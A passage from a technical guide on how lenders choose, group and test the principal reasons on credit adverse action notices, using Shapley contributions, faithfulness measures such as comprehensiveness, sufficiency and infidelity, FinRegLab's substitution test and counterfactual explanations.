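| Five reasons, with the monthly balances as one group | 1.51 | 4.5 |

Cutting the list to four features makes it much simpler, but grouping the balances simplifies it almost as much and leaves nothing out. This is a strong reason to try grouping first, at least when the small contributions belong together.

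The measure is an imperfect guide to how long a list should be. Subhash and colleagues call it convenient to compute but note that it may not match how people think of complexity. It ignores signs, so it would be the same if her credit history had counted against her, though readers may find a list with mixed signs harder to follow. It also ignores accuracy. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one explanation of a prediction assigns −1 to the first feature and 0 to the second, while another explanation of the same prediction assigns 0 to the first and +1 to the second. Both have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, even though they contradict each other. Their average, −0.5 and +0.5, has the highest possible entropy for two features.

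Bhatt and colleagues use the example to motivate algorithms that combine several explanations into one that is no more complex than any of them. Lenders should be careful with this idea, because if two methods disagree about the main reason, picking the simpler answer hides the disagreement from the applicant without resolving it.

Subhash and colleagues also describe a measure called effective complexity, which depends on the model's output. It is the smallest number of important features needed to keep the prediction error within a set tolerance. A simple version for the refused applicant keeps her largest contributions, sets everything else to the reference and counts how many are needed for a refusal. Her probability of default is 0.293 with five features and 0.310 with six, so the refusal requires six features, two of them monthly balances. That is more than a notice usually has room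 for, but far fewer than the fifteen needed to cover 95% of the absolute total.

### Noise and ties at the cut

The sixteen contributions are exact because the model is additive. A lender with a more complex model often has to estimate contributions by sampling. Zhang and colleagues assume that a sampled Shapley value is normally distributed around the true value. Suppose a feature's true contribution is 0.08, the standard deviation of the error is 0.03, and the lender shows only contributions above 0.10. The lender shows the feature if the error is greater than 0.02, or two thirds of a standard deviation, which happens about 25% of the time.

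With twelve such features and independent errors, an average of three would pass, and the chance that none would is 3%. If the lender repeated the calculation with the same model and the same applicant record, each of the twelve would have a 38% chance of moving onto or off the list.

The features that pass also look more important than they are. A feature with a true contribution of 0.08 passes the threshold only when its estimate is too high, so such features would show an average contribution of about 0.12 when they appear on the list. Zhang and colleagues use the same effect to look for errors in explanations of images, by examining the pixels with the highest and lowest contributions because their estimates are the most likely to be biased.

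The largest-k rule has the same weakness wherever two contributions are close. Suppose a screen shows the applicant's three largest contributions regardless of sign, and her credit history (−0.31) takes third place ahead of her time in her current job (+0.30). If the lender had estimated both with the same sampling error, they would swap places in about 41% of runs. The swap would replace a feature that helped her with one that hurt her. It would also raise the default probability calculated from the three listed features alone from 0.22, an approval, to 0.34, a refusal.

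A contribution whose true value is 0.08 has a 25% chance of being estimated above 0.10. To reduce that chance to 2.5%, the lender would have to cut the standard deviation of the estimate to about 0.01, which takes roughly nine times as many samples. More sampling cannot separate twelve features whose true contributions are equal.

FinRegLab reports that some lenders monitor whether similar applicants receive the same reasons for similar refusals. When contributions tie at the cutoff, this check could fail even if the model and the explanation method are working properly. A lender that monitors only the reasons it gave applicants can't easily tell a tie from a real inconsistency, so it should also store the contributions just below the cutoff.

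### Joint effects below the cut

Shapley values can put an important feature below the cutoff even without noise. In the earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues, a two-reason notice names delinquency (3) and credit inquiries (2.5). It omits short credit history and high utilization, which get 2 each from a joint effect of 4, although correcting either one would remove the full 4.

The omitted remainder is then 4 out of 9.5, or 42%, which is larger than either reason on the notice. If this applicant had missed the pass mark by 3.5, correcting her utilization would have got her approved, but correcting either problem the lender gave her would not.

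This weakens the best argument for the largest-k rule. The notice contains the two reasons with the highest average contribution, but a contribution is a share of the credit for the score. When features interact, a feature with a large effect can have a small share.

FinRegLab describes a check that would catch this case. The lender takes a reason it dropped, replaces the values behind it with those of a good applicant, and compares the improvement in the score with the improvement from the reasons it printed. Replacing the utilization figure would lower the log-odds by 4, compared with 3 for delinquency, so the lender would know something was wrong with its ranking.

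The check works less well for other kinds of omission. If the lender applied it to the monthly balances one at a time, correcting each one would improve the score by only 0.08, too little to be flagged, even though together they contribute 0.96. The check would also miss the opposite kind of interaction, in which either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty of 4, because correcting only one of them leaves the penalty in place.

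Treating the two features as a single reason would work for both kinds of interaction. The pair's contribution is 4 whether the penalty requires both problems or just one, so it would come first on the notice. The wording would have to differ, because the applicant can correct either problem if the penalty requires both, but has to correct both if one is enough to trigger it. The lender would also have to find such pairs, which is a lot of work with hundreds of features, and different applicants may need different pairs.

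### Reducing what a cut hides

For the refused applicant with sixteen contributions, grouping her monthly balances into one reason helps more than any change to the cut-off rule. A notice with four adverse reasons then covers everything that counted against her: balances (0.96), late payments (0.60), credit applications (0.45) and time in her job (0.30). Grouping also reduces the effect of noise. If each balance's contribution had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the error in their sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The group's contribution would be about nine standard deviations above zero, compared with fewer than three for a single balance.

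This works because twelve monthly balances are one subject. It would not work for a dozen unrelated facts.

The next best option is a line for all other factors, which is easy to add to a screen. The example for *plot.break_down* in iBreakDown, another R package, explains a prediction of whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. Its rows are labelled "+ male", "+ young", "+ cheap ticket" and "+ other factors". The model uses only gender, age and fare, so the last row should be zero, and the reader can see that nothing is missing. For the refused applicant, the row would be +0.96 if the chart named the four largest features. In a letter without figures, the lender could write that twelve smaller factors together counted against her more than any reason listed. That sentence could supplement the principal reasons but could hardly replace one, because principal reasons have to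 be specific.

A single line for all other factors can hide contributions that offset each other. If a lender shows this applicant only the three largest adverse features, the omitted factors add up to 0.96 − 0.31 = 0.65, which makes the missing balances look less important than they are. Two totals are better, one for the omitted factors that raised the risk and one for those that lowered it.

A coverage percentage tells readers how much of the score the list accounts for, provided the lender also states what it is a percentage of. The four features of at least 0.10 cover 63% of the absolute total but 52% of the net gap. The three of them that are adverse cover 68% of the net gap but only 58% of the total that counted against the applicant. For a list of adverse reasons, the share of that adverse total seems the least misleading. A percentage of the net gap can exceed 100%, and it would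 if the lender listed all fifteen features that counted against her, which add up to 2.31 against a gap of 2.00.

A lender can also compare the remainder with the margin by which the applicant failed. In an additive model, the features shown are enough for a refusal only if

omitted remainder < applicant's log-odds − log-odds at the pass mark

The applicant's margin is 0.85. The list of the four largest features leaves a remainder of 0.96, which is larger than the margin, so the list fails this check and the lender should reconsider it. The list of three adverse features leaves a remainder of only 0.65, so it passes, even though it omits the same twelve balances and her credit history as well. Offsets need the same care in this check as in the line for other factors.

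Whether to show offsets depends on the reader's task. A caseworker forming her own view of a case needs to know what lowered the score as well as what raised it. An adverse action notice has to explain a refusal, so listing "length of credit history" among the reasons would confuse an applicant whose history had helped her. The lender could mention it in a separate sentence.

Lenders and developers need to decide in advance how to handle near-ties. If the fourth and fifth reasons are almost equal, a lender can print both, because the CFPB does not mandate a specific number. If a dozen unrelated reasons are equal, the lender needs a fixed rule for choosing among them, such as preferring reasons that the applicant can check for errors. On a screen, the developer can mark the features as tied or show how uncertain each contribution is. iBreakDown's *Plot Generic for Break Down Uncertainty Objects*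 draws a boxplot for each contribution by default, so a user can see whether the ranges of two features overlap before relying on their order.

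## Testing whether the shown reasons match the model

Lenders can test their reasons by altering an applicant's record and rerunning the model. The alterations to try depend on what readers take a reason to mean. An applicant who reads "late payments" on a notice could conclude that her refusal depended on them, so her score would have been better without them. She could also conclude that the listed reasons were enough to get her refused. If a screen shows a figure beside the reason, she may expect removing the late payments to change her score by that amount.

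Whether a problem is enough to trigger a penalty and whether the penalty depends on that problem need separate tests, because one can be true while the other is false. If either of two problems is enough and an applicant has both, removing only one wouldn't remove the penalty. If the penalty requires both problems, removing either one would remove it, though neither is enough alone. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of reasons doesn't make clear which of these relationships is meant, so anyone who tests the list has to decide which one to test.

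### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is the amount the score falls when the lender replaces the features it has shown. Sufficiency is the amount the score falls when the lender keeps only those features and replaces all the others:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)

Here s is the model's score for the outcome, such as the probability of default, x is the applicant's record and R is the set of shown features. x∖R is the record with the features in R set to reference values, and x_R is the record with all the other features set to reference values. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score depended on the shown features. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means those features produce most of the score by themselves. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 for text classifiers, where the tester deletes words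 instead of replacing values.

The applicant with sixteen contributions had a default probability of 0.500, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.30. Only four of her features passed the threshold of 0.10. These are the results for that list:

| Record | Log-odds | Probability of default | Fall from 0.500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four shown features replaced | −1.04 | 0.261 | 0.239 (comprehensiveness) |
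| Only the four shown features kept | −0.96 | 0.277 | 0.223 (sufficiency) |
| Everything replaced | −2.00 | 0.119 | 0.381 |

The comprehensiveness score looks good because replacing the four features removes well over half of the difference between the applicant and the reference borrower and turns the refusal into an approval. But the sufficiency score shows the effect of omitting the twelve monthly card balances. With only the four features, the lender would have approved her.

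In an additive model, comprehensiveness measured in log-odds is the sum of the shown contributions (1.04), and sufficiency is the sum of the omitted ones (0.96). A lender with such a model can skip the test and report the omitted sum. When features interact, sufficiency can differ from that sum. In Shanklin and colleagues' example of an applicant with four problems, a notice that named delinquency and high utilization would omit two problems with Shapley values of 2 and 2.5, which sum to 4.5. But the score would fall by 6.5 if the lender kept only the two named problems, because high utilization has no effect without a short credit history.

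Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both improve when a list leaves out more reasons. If the lender also drops the applicant's credit history, which counted in her favour, comprehensiveness rises from 0.239 to 0.294 and sufficiency improves from 0.223 to 0.157, even though the list still omits the twelve balances.

A simpler version of the two measures records only whether the decision changes. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses this version for text models. By its definitions, the list of four features passes on comprehensiveness and fails on sufficiency. The simpler version suits a refusal, where the applicant cares which side of the pass mark she falls on, but it gives the same result whether the probability misses the mark by a little or a lot, so it is better to record both the decision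 and the probability.

### Testing the sizes

If a display shows figures, the lender can check whether they predict what the model does. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, is the average squared error of those predictions:

infidelity = E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

I is a change to the record, and φᵀI is the change in score that the contributions predict. The expression in square brackets is the actual change in score. E is the average over all the changes the tester tries. If each feature is coded as 1 for the applicant's value and 0 for the reference value, φᵀI is the sum of the contributions of the replaced features. Lower infidelity is better.

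Faithfulness correlation uses the same two quantities but checks only whether they rise and fall together:

faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ φᵢ over S, s(x) − s(x∖S))

Bhatt and colleagues choose one size for the set S, pick random sets of that size, and correlate the predicted falls in the score with the actual ones. The best possible correlation is 1. They caution that a sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate.

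The list of four features does very well on this measure if the lender counts each omitted contribution as zero. The correlation in log-odds is 0.99 for every possible set size, even though the list omits 0.96 of a net gap of 2.00. Random sets of the same size contain similar numbers of monthly balances, so leaving out the balances lowers every prediction by a similar amount, which barely affects the correlation.

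The correlation can also miss an error in sign. Suppose the lender's software wrongly added 0.40 to all sixteen contributions. The applicant's credit history would change from −0.31 to +0.09, from a strength to a weakness. The correlation would still be 1, because the sums for all sets with the same number of features would rise by the same amount. A lender that relied on this measure could therefore show the applicant a false reason.

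Infidelity would detect the sign error, but whether it detects the missing balances depends on which changes the lender tries. If the lender replaces one feature at a time, the infidelity of the four-feature list is only 0.005, since each omitted balance causes an error of 0.08. If the lender replaces all twelve balances together, the squared error is 0.92. Like the cut-off rule, a test that changes one feature at a time can miss small contributions that add up to a large one.

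### FinRegLab's substitution test

FinRegLab describes a test of stated reasons in which the replacement values come from real people. It has five steps:

1. Score a sample of applicants, select those the model would refuse, and generate their reasons.
2. For one refused applicant and one of her reasons, pick a donor at random from the best applicants.
3. Replace all the variables behind that reason with the donor's values at once.
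4. Score the altered record, and check that the score has improved and the reason has dropped in rank.
5. Repeat with other donors and record the average improvement with a confidence interval. Then do the same for the other reasons and the other applicants.

FinRegLab illustrates this with its applicant who had several kinds of late card payment. The donor has none, and the contributions change as follows:

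| Reason | Original record | With the donor's late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Card delinquencies | 0.70 | 0 |
| Utilization | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Unsecured balances | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Delinquencies drop off the list of reasons and the predicted risk falls, which supports the original reason. The other contributions rise slightly, which wouldn't happen in an additive model with a fixed reference.

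In step 4, an improvement in the score is stronger evidence than a drop in the feature's rank, because the lender computes the new ranking with the same explanation method it is testing. A flawed method could therefore pass the ranking check. Suppose a method credits a feature that the model doesn't use, as the conditional approach does when features are correlated. The feature might still drop in rank after the swap, but the score would stay the same, so the lender would know that the reason was false.

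These steps show whether the printed reasons matter, but not whether the lender left out a better one. FinRegLab therefore suggests running the same test on reasons further down the ranking to check that they improve the score less than the printed ones. This catches a feature whose Shapley value understates its effect, but it misses the combined effect of many small contributions because the lender tests them one at a time.

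The choice of donors can also produce false alarms. The invented lender's applicant has 15 years of credit history, which is more than the typical approved borrower has. If the donor has 40 years, the test would still suggest that the lender had omitted credit history as a major reason. The lender can avoid this by drawing donors from the group it used as the reference. If it wants to know how the applicant compares with its best applicants, it should change the reference too.

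FinRegLab acknowledges that the test "does not provide perfect ground truth". A high risk can show up in several variables at once, and variables can be related even when the lender hasn't grouped them.

### The 2023 study of commercial tools

The substitution test is adapted from a study by FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports tests of explanation tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. The report updates results that Blattner and Spiess first published in April 2022, so it is weak evidence of how those companies' products perform now.

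The researchers built four credit models: a logistic regression, a small neural network with only a few features, a gradient-boosted model, and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Four of the companies also contributed their own models. All the models were trained on credit bureau records representing US consumers from 2009 to 2017. Each company then applied its tool to the same models and reported which features had led to individual refusals.

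Blattner and Spiess checked these features in two ways. They changed the features in a favourable direction to see how far the predicted risk fell, and they looked at whether the model also tended to refuse applicants with similar credit characteristics. The second check resembles a sufficiency test but has the advantage of using real applicants instead of artificial records.

Some tools did well on both checks. Changing the features they identified reduced the predicted risk by more than changing random features, or even features closely correlated with the identified ones. Other tools identified features that reduced the risk no more than the correlated features did, or no more than random ones. In a later summary, FinRegLab reported that many SHAP-based tools were among the better performers. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models.

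Doing better than random features is a weak test of a list of reasons. For the applicant with sixteen contributions, replacing the four shown features lowers her log-odds by 1.04, compared with an average of 0.5 for four random features, but the list still fails the sufficiency test. Comparing the shown features with closely correlated ones is a stricter test, because a tool could do better than chance by showing a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses.

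The study didn't test the reasons that applicants read. The credit bureau required the researchers to mask the descriptions of some features, so they couldn't put the results into the wording of a notice. They also had no independent record of which features mattered most, so they could compare the tools with each other and with the benchmarks but couldn't say how accurately any tool identified those features. Blattner and Spiess knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools for consumer lending, and FinRegLab still relied on the study in 2026. FinRegLab's newer test replaces all the variables behind a reason together, which addresses part of the gap, but FinRegLab presents it as a procedure for lenders and gives no results.

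### Why the measures disagree

Two measures can favour different notices for the same applicant. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds, delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. Suppose there is room for two reasons:

| Reasons on the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
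|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Delinquency and utilization | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Short history and utilization | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The list with delinquency and utilization scores better on comprehensiveness, because correcting the utilization figure removes the whole joint effect. The list with delinquency and inquiries scores better on sufficiency, because each of those features raises the risk on its own. The disagreement comes from the interaction, not from an error in either measure. It can't arise in an additive model with a single reference, because both scores then depend only on the sum of the shown contributions.

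Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also disagree with both of the other measures. They construct a model with four features that gives the record in question a score of 20. Replacing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the two largest contributions in each as its list of reasons.

| Contributions of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
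|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of replacing any one feature, but it comes last on the other two measures. If the tester keeps only its top two features, the score is 1 out of 20. The model has strong interactions between features, but it isn't especially strange, since giving a feature its actual value instead of its reference value never lowers the score.

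To explain such reversals, Shanklin and colleagues divide each measure into three choices:

- **Comparisons** are the altered records that the tester looks at. For comprehensiveness, the tester replaces the shown features, and for sufficiency all the others. Some measures use many list lengths and average the results. That is useful for studying a method, but an applicant receives only one list, so most of those lengths are irrelevant to her.
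- **Assessment** is what counts as a good result for each altered record. With comprehensiveness, the score should fall. A related measure called prediction gap on important features counts any change, up or down. This would be a poor choice for refusals, because it rewards a list for naming a feature whose alteration makes the applicant look riskier.
- **Aggregation** is how the tester combines the results. Infidelity is an average, which penalizes predictions that are all too low. Faithfulness correlation doesn't penalize them, which explains why it missed the monthly balances.

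They conclude that the measures all require an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but differ in the details of that requirement. On this view, a lender should ask which details fit the purpose of the explanation and defend its answer, rather than look for the one correct measure.

This is persuasive for the eight measures Shanklin and colleagues analyse, though their framework makes the conclusion easier to reach because it includes only measures that compare the model's scores on different inputs. They limit their conclusion to measures of this kind. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal calculation would disagree with them about what accuracy means. Most lenders can probably ignore that disagreement, because applicants care about how the model responds to their records.

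Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also disagree in practice, at least for text. Sun and colleagues tested two language models on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and checking claims against evidence. They compared explanations that highlight single words with explanations that highlight related pairs of words or phrases, keeping the number of highlighted words the same. Single words did better on comprehensiveness, and pairs did better on sufficiency. One plausible reason is that removing a few crucial words is enough to disrupt a prediction, but reproducing it requires connected phrases. A developer who used only one measure would have chosen a type of explanation without noticing that the other type scored better on the other measure.

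The purposes of an adverse action notice help a lender choose which tests to run. An applicant who finds an error will usually correct one item, so a lender that wants to help her find errors should test what happens when it replaces one reason at a time. The lender also may not leave out a principal reason, so it has to test the reasons it omitted as well, and a single number can't cover both tests.

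### Records that could not exist

All these tests mix values from two records, so they can create impossible applicants, as the independent approach to absent features does. FinRegLab's applicant had $124,058 of unsecured debt. If the lender replaces the applicant's utilization with a donor's 10% but leaves the debt unchanged, the altered record implies credit limits of about $1.24 million, assuming all the debt is on cards. A large change in the score may reflect this odd combination rather than the importance of utilization.

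FinRegLab's method reduces this problem because all the values behind a reason come from the same donor. It doesn't help when related variables belong to different reasons, as utilization and unsecured balances do here. As an extra check, the lender could change both variables together. It could also choose donors who resemble the applicant in everything except the reason it is testing, but this changes the comparison and may change which reason matters most, as in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

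Sarpong and Commey describe another remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on the remaining data and measures how much accuracy drops. If the method works, accuracy should drop much more than it does after removing features at random. Because the new model was trained without those features, the altered records resemble its training data.

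ROAR is of little use for checking a notice because it evaluates a method across a whole dataset, using a model that the lender never applied to anyone. It can also underestimate a feature. If the tester removes utilization but leaves the balance and the credit limit, the retrained model can reconstruct utilization from those two and lose almost no accuracy, even though the original model relied on it heavily. For a single refusal, testing the actual model with realistic donors seems better, although some uncertainty remains.

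### Tests that a method cannot fail

Passing a test is weak evidence that the reasons match the model if the explanation method was built to pass it. Some evaluators check whether the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. As Sarpong and Commey point out, methods that guarantee this property pass automatically.

Infidelity can be circular too. For any given set of changes, a formula gives the contributions that minimize it, so the tester's choice of changes largely determines which contributions score best. For the applicant with the joint effect of 4, if the tester replaces one feature at a time, the contributions 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 have an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley values 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 have an infidelity of 2. If the tester replaces the short history and the high utilization together, the Shapley values predict the fall of 4 exactly,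 while the other contributions predict 8. With the weights that KernelSHAP uses, Shapley values always have the lowest infidelity of any contributions that add up to the gap.

Shanklin and colleagues found the same circularity when they worked out which evaluation would justify the Wells Fargo procedure for choosing principal reasons. The tester replaces random sets of factors, with weights based on the Shapley formula, and correlates the fall in the score with the share of the notice's reasons that each set contains. The notice with the largest Shapley values always ranks first, so a bank using this evaluation would always find its own choices best. The researchers built the evaluation to show what the procedure assumes, and they don't recommend it as a test.

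Circular tests can reveal programming errors, such as a variable mapped to the wrong reason or a reference file that nobody updated, but they can't show that the method was a good choice. For that, the lender needs comparisons that the method didn't use. It is better to keep the same reference group in these comparisons, because changing it would change the question, as it did for the applicant with 15 years of history. The lender can vary other things, for example by using donors from the group who weren't in the original calculation or by replacing different combinations of reasons.

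### Testing the list that the applicant reads

Most of these measures were designed to evaluate the full set of contributions or the features with the highest ranks. An applicant sees neither. The lender should therefore start from the finished notice, after it has grouped and cut the reasons, and do the following:

1. Translate each printed phrase back into the variables behind it. "Card balances" might cover all twelve months or only March.
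2. Draw several dozen donors from the reference group, preferably people near the pass mark.
3. Replace one printed reason at a time. The predicted risk should fall. If the phrase states a direction, such as "too high", the donors' values should lie on the other side.
4. Replace all the printed reasons together. The model should now approve the applicant.
5. Keep only the printed reasons and take everything else from the donor. The model should still refuse her.
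6. Replace only the adverse reasons that the notice leaves out. The model should still refuse her.
7. Replace the omitted reasons one at a time, then in any pairs or groups that might interact, and compare each improvement with that of the weakest printed reason.

Step 6 is needed because the applicant's strengths can offset the printed reasons. In step 5, the lender replaces those strengths along with everything else, which can make an incomplete list look sufficient. Step 6 leaves them in place, so the printed reasons have to outweigh them. The table applies steps 4 to 6 to four possible lists for the applicant with sixteen contributions, using the reference borrower as the only donor. The figures are probabilities of default.

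| List | Step 4: printed reasons replaced | Step 5: only printed reasons kept | Step 6: omitted adverse reasons replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features of at least 0.10 | 0.261 (approve) | 0.277 (approve) | 0.277 (approve) |
| The three of those that are adverse | 0.206 (approve) | 0.343 (refuse) | 0.277 (approve) |
| Those three and the March balance | 0.193 (approve) | 0.361 (refuse) | 0.293 (approve) |
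| Those three and all twelve balances as one reason | 0.090 (approve) | 0.577 (refuse) | 0.500 (refuse) |

Only the grouped list passes all three steps. A lender would print the list with the March balance if it simply took the four largest adverse contributions. That list passes steps 4 and 5 but fails the remaining one, because the applicant would have been approved if her other eleven balances had matched the reference borrower's.

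The decisions in the table would be harder to interpret if the donors were near the pass mark. When a donor only just qualified, almost any adverse reason will get the record refused, so nearly every list passes step 5. The lender should then pay more attention to the change in probability and to step 6.

Step 6 can be too strict for applicants who narrowly missed approval. If someone missed the pass mark by 0.25 and has eight adverse contributions of at least 0.3 each, their notice will fail unless it lists all eight. Such a failure doesn't prove the notice is wrong, but it does show that the omitted reasons could have changed the decision, so the lender should consider grouping them or printing more of them.

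For a notice with four reasons, steps 3 to 6 require seven altered records for each donor, or 350 runs of the model with 50 donors. A lender can usually do this for every refusal before it sends the letter. It should report how many notices failed each step as well as the average change in the score, because the average can be good even when a minority of notices left out what decided the applicant's case.

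## What a list of contributions cannot show

A lender that has tested its reasons by rerunning the model knows how the score responds to changes in an applicant's record, but may still know nothing about the steps that produced the score. Standard Shapley values depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so two models that always give the same output for the same input get the same contributions, even if they compute it differently. Sarpong and Commey call this property implementation invariance.

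### The same decisions by different steps

Consider two short programs that decide on credit applications:

```
Program A
if late payments are 3 or more: refuse
otherwise, if utilization is above 80%: refuse
otherwise: approve

Program B
if utilization is above 80%: refuse
otherwise, if late payments are 3 or more: refuse
otherwise: approve
```

Both programs refuse the same people. Suppose an applicant has four late payments and 90% utilization. Program A refuses her at the first line and never reads her utilization, while program B never reads her late payments. If the lender codes a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and compares her with someone who has neither problem, each feature gets a Shapley value of one half under either program.

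Someone who asks for the model's reasoning may want to know how the decision depends on the record. In both programs, either problem is enough for a refusal, so this applicant would have to correct both problems. The person may also want to know which steps led to the refusal. The contributions can't show that, because the person can't tell from them which program the lender ran.

The difference could matter legally, because a lender that refuses automatically on a single ground must name that ground. With program A, that ground would arguably be her late payments alone, yet the explanation attributes half of the refusal to her utilization. But if the notice named only her late payments, she wouldn't learn that her utilization would get her refused next time.

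With programs this short, the lender can record which rule applied. A gradient-boosted model with hundreds of trees goes through far too many steps to put on a notice, so "the model's reasoning" can realistically mean only how the score depends on the inputs. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness this way, as accuracy about the model's behaviour on one input. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to the process behind the prediction, and by that standard an explanation that fits both programs equally well is incomplete.

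### What a small change would do

Even as a description of the model's behaviour, a contribution shows little about what the model does for inputs close to the applicant's. Suppose an applicant has 60% utilization, the reference borrower has 30%, and three additive models treat utilization differently. The table shows the effect of utilization on the log-odds of default in each model, relative to 30%.

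| Curve near 60% | At 30% | At 50% | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Falling | 0 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Flat | 0 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

Utilization contributes +1.2 in all three models. If the applicant lowers her utilization to 50%, her log-odds fall by 0.4 with the rising curve, rise by 0.4 with the falling curve and stay the same with the flat one.

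*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. First, the contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference group. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each contribution must depend only on that feature's own function.

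The theorem also has two conditions. The feature must be continuous, and some of its reference values must lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. The type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as most neural networks are. Under these conditions, for any contribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model of that type has both.

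A person who sees only the contribution therefore can't reliably tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score, or whether a small change would have any effect. Formally, any test that uses only the contribution has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the test looks for falling curves, sensitivity is the chance that it reports a fall when the curve falls, and specificity is the chance that it reports no fall when the curve rises. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. Tossing a coin instead of using the contribution would give 0.5 for each, which is as good as the limit allows.

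To test whether the theorem matters outside the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, including one about credit approvals. They tested whether contributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the record, such as LIME or the slope of the output, sometimes did much better on the tables. The experiments didn't include tree models, which many lenders use, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to worst-case models.

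The theorem doesn't imply that any contribution is false. In the example, going from 30% to 60% utilization does raise the log-odds by 1.2 in all three models. But the theorem rules out inferring from that number what a further change would do. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the slope is the same everywhere. A monotonic constraint would also exclude the falling curve, but not the flat one.

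A lender that wants to know what a change would do can also rerun the model, which is the remedy Bilodeau and colleagues suggest. They consider a test that tries n random values of a feature and looks for any effect above a set size. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, the test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect that counts, δ is the largest change in the feature and L is the maximum rate. With ε at 0.01, δ at 0.05 and L at 1, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90%. This guarantee doesn't cover tree models, because their output changes in jumps, so a lender using one should try more values.

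### Three explanations of one refusal

Altered records can also serve as explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the record that would have changed the decision. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee.

Suppose the invented lender with the three-feature model refuses anyone whose log-odds of default are above −1.6, the level of the borrower who was barely approved. A new applicant has 90% utilization, one late payment and 6 years of credit history. Her log-odds are −0.1, which is a default probability of about 48%.

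| Type of explanation | Explanation of her refusal |
|---|---|
| Contributions, compared with the typical approved borrower | Utilization +1.8, late payment +0.8, length of history +0.4 |
| Minimal sufficient subset | 90% utilization and 6 years of history |
| Counterfactual | She would have been approved if her utilization were 40% |

The subset in the table guarantees a refusal because her log-odds would be −0.9 even with no late payments. Neither feature is enough alone, since a 40-year history would outweigh 90% utilization, and someone with 6 years of history and no card debt or late payments would be approved. (If the lender set the other features to the typical approved borrower's values, as in a sufficiency test, utilization alone would be enough.)

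All three explanations are true, but each leaves something out. The contributions don't show the applicant that correcting her utilization would get her approved and correcting her late payment would not. The subset omits the late payment, although without it she would need to lower her utilization only to about 67%. The counterfactual omits both her late payment and her short history. It is also one of many, since she would have been approved with 60% utilization and no late payments, or with 21 years of history.

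*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds a similar trade-off between two broad forms of counterfactual. Counterfactuals that give necessary reasons are concise but may not exist for a given decision, while those that give sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous.

Strengths and weaknesses that cancel out are hard to show with either contributions or sufficient subsets. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a beer review that praises an "amazing appearance" and a "good smell" but complains of a "bad taste". A simple model scores these 1, 0.6 and −0.6, and adds the scores to get 1. The minimal sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance", so it leaves out the smell and the taste.

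Shapley values include the cancelling words, but they don't show that the two aspects cancel exactly. "Good" gets 0.40 and "bad" −0.23, while "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, even though the model treats all aspects alike. Camburu and colleagues suggest using both types of explanation together. This seems worthwhile for a caseworker, because a serious concern may still need attention even when a strength offsets it.

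### The assumptions behind counterfactuals

The usefulness of counterfactuals depends on assumptions about the applicant's life, even though they look more practical than contributions. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a change in a feature doesn't always correspond to something a person can do. Someone who needs a higher income might change jobs, which resets her length of employment and could get her refused again.

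Time can also change several features at once. Suppose the new applicant takes a year to pay down her cards and misses no payments. Her late payment drops out of the past year's count and her history reaches 7 years, so she only has to lower her utilization to 70%. The 40% figure was correct on the day of the decision, but it would have led her to pay off more than necessary.

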